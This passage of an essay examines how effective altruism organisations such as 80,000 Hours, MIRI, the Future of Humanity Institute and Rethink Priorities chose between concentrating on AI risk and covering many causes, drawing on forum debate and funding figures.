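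MIRI (2025) planned to write less new material in 2026 and to help others who were warning their own audiences about superintelligence. It has since started a news channel about AI, and in October it updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of global cooperation on AI. The same month its president, Nate Soares, told an interviewer he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 50%. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), he wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI.

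Someone who shares Soares's estimate has little reason to consider other risks. If AI is ten years away and carries a 50% risk, the formula from the worked example implies that the next unit of work is about 13 times as valuable on AI as on other risks, even with ten times as many people already working on AI. With Ord's estimate of 10%, it is only about 1.4 times as valuable. The formula assumes that work on AI and work on other risks are equally tractable. MIRI no longer believes that alignment research can succeed in time, which explains why it shifted its effort from research to other work on AI.

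### 80,000 Hours and AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had also written about pandemics, nuclear war, factory farming and many other subjects. It gave short timelines as a main reason for its decision to focus more on AGI, writing in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people had limited time to influence AI before governments settled the laws, and that it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI properly along with everything else.

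Covering other causes took more time away from AI in some of the charity's programmes than in others. Listing a biosecurity job hardly interferes with listing one in AI, so the job board could stay fairly broad. Writing an article on another cause leaves the writer less time for AI, so the charity largely stopped producing new ones, though it would keep the old ones online. Deciding programme by programme is better than choosing breadth or focus for the whole organisation, because the organisation can then narrow just the programmes where breadth takes substantial time from its main cause.

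The new focus described in 80,000 Hours (2026) includes AI-enabled pandemics and extreme concentrations of power, along with AI systems that seek power for themselves. Staff choose work by how much it would help AI to go well, rather than by how closely it relates to AI. Someone who wants to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic can therefore still get advice there, but someone interested in asteroids mostly can't.

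Many people on the EA Forum objected. Rockwell would have preferred to leave the existing organisation as it was and start a new one for AI, because nobody could quickly replace the existing one's reputation and search ranking. Fenwick replied that the charity had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that its main decision was what to do with the staff and programmes it already had. The Singularity Institute had avoided some of this trouble in 2013 because other organisations took over the activities it dropped.

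zdgroff pointed out that about 30% of people in the effective altruism movement say they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't focused on their favourite cause, and that for most of them this isn't existential risk. If a narrower message drove away 30% of the audience, the remaining people would have to do 43% more good each to make up for it. Arden Koehler, who leads the charity's web programme, accepted that the audience might shrink. She thought the change could still do more good overall, because careers differ so much in their impact and the cause someone works on is part of the reason. She also hoped that the urgency would attract older people. A 43% improvement is quite possible if AI is as important as the charity believes, but it has no published measure of whether this has happened.

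Noah Birnbaum, who helps to run a student group in Chicago, said that it would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. The group had been recommending the charity as a good source of advice on every kind of career in effective altruism, and its organisers were already uneasy about how much it favoured AI. A former organiser added that student groups would have to find another source of advice for new members who hadn't chosen a cause. Nick Laing felt that sending them to 80,000 Hours would be a bait and switch, but Neel Nanda thought it was better for the charity to be open about where its advice leads than to appear neutral. Both points seem right, because being open is fairer to students but doesn't give undecided ones another source of advice.

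Others wanted to know what would make the charity change its mind. One commenter asked what would happen to its credibility if AI stopped improving at an impressive but unthreatening level. untanglerfish suggested that the charity promise to broaden its focus again if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models hadn't passed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong, but named no figures. In a later discussion, Koehler said the underlying difficulty was staying open to new evidence while pursuing a plan with enough focus for it to work.

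The 2025 announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030, but since January 2026 it has said "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above one half. It has still kept its focus on AI. That could be reasonable, because in the basic worked example AI work comes out ahead if AGI arrives at any time within 14 years. But without a published threshold, an outsider can't tell whether the charity would respond to a larger change in forecasts.

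Short timelines also affected how the charity works. It had stopped its headhunting programme in 2021, partly because early data suggested the programme was less cost-effective than career advice. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), it restarted the programme in 2023 partly because transformative AI looked closer, which makes work that produces results sooner more attractive. By the time of that review, staff had carried out 491 searches on behalf of employers and knew of about 24 people who had found jobs partly as a result, or about one for every 20 searches.

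The review reports that the new strategy had gone well internally and that staff seemed more energetic. It also says it is more positive than it would otherwise have been, because it is short and challenges are harder to write about clearly. A 34-minute video about the *AI 2027* scenario had 5.1 million views. These figures show that the charity can reach people and help some of them find work, but not how much less dangerous AI is as a result, or what the same staff would have achieved by advising people on pandemics.

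### Organisations that stayed broad

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, studied AI, pandemics, nuclear war and the philosophy behind all of them. Its researchers produced much of what people now use to compare these risks, including Ord's estimates and Cotton-Barratt's rule for comparing extra work on two problems. This may be the best evidence for having one organisation study several risks. Comparing risks requires studying more than one, and an organisation that works only on AI has less reason to do that.

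Its breadth was partly a result of how it was funded. In a discussion of whether to donate to it or to the Singularity Institute, a member of its staff explained that it didn't have enough unrestricted money, so researchers had to apply for academic grants and do some work that they thought less important. A two-year research post cost about $200,000, and one participant guessed that only one in every two or three people hired would be as useful as Ord. A donor who wanted research on AI could partly avoid the funding problem by paying for a post on that subject alone.

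The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy at Oxford had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The stated reason was not the institute's range of subjects or anyone's forecast for AI, so the closure is poor evidence against covering many subjects. It does show that an organisation's ability to change course can depend on an institution it doesn't control.

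Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) still funds both AI safety and biosecurity, along with causes unrelated to existential risk. It announced $175 million for GiveWell's recommended charities for 2026, according to *EA organization updates January 2026* (2026), and also supports work on farm animals and economic growth. In 2016, Karnofsky gave uncertainty and diminishing returns as the reasons for funding several causes, and these reasons don't depend on when AI arrives.

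A funder's split between AI and biosecurity needs a separate justification, because both causes can belong to the same worldview. The main grantmakers together expect to give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. If returns to yearly spending are logarithmic, the next dollar for AI is worth less than a third of what it was. A funder that thought its last dollars for AI and biosecurity were equally good in 2025 would therefore have to believe that AI had become more than three times as dangerous or as easy to influence to justify keeping its biosecurity spending unchanged. A rise in the chance of early AI could partly justify that belief, and so could having many more good projects to fund than a year ago.

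Rethink Priorities is much smaller and has also stayed broad. It works on global health, animal welfare, AI and the possibility of digital minds, and it surveys public opinion. It has added a new AI strategy team without giving up its other subjects. It believes it could use at least $9.3 million in 2026, compared with its core budget of $7.5 million. It hopes to help funders compare opportunities across causes and to find new problems before many others work on them. Breadth is its comparative advantage because comparing causes requires understanding several of them. However, these claims come from an appeal for donations, and Rethink Priorities has as much reason to praise its own approach as a focused organisation would.

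The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider movement, also decided not to concentrate on AI. Its chief of staff, Oscar Howie, wrote in a comment under 80,000 Hours' announcement that the Centre would keep promoting principles for choosing among causes instead of recommending a single cause. He didn't think 80,000 Hours had abandoned those principles, and he expected the Centre to fill some of the gaps 80,000 Hours left.

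Other commenters suggested sending undecided students to Probably Good, a broader careers charity, and those interested in animals to Animal Advocacy Careers. 80,000 Hours said there was room for a new organisation to help people who want to work on nuclear weapons or on pandemics unconnected with AI. A small organisation can safely focus on one risk if others cover the rest, but 80,000 Hours announced its decision before anyone had agreed to do that.
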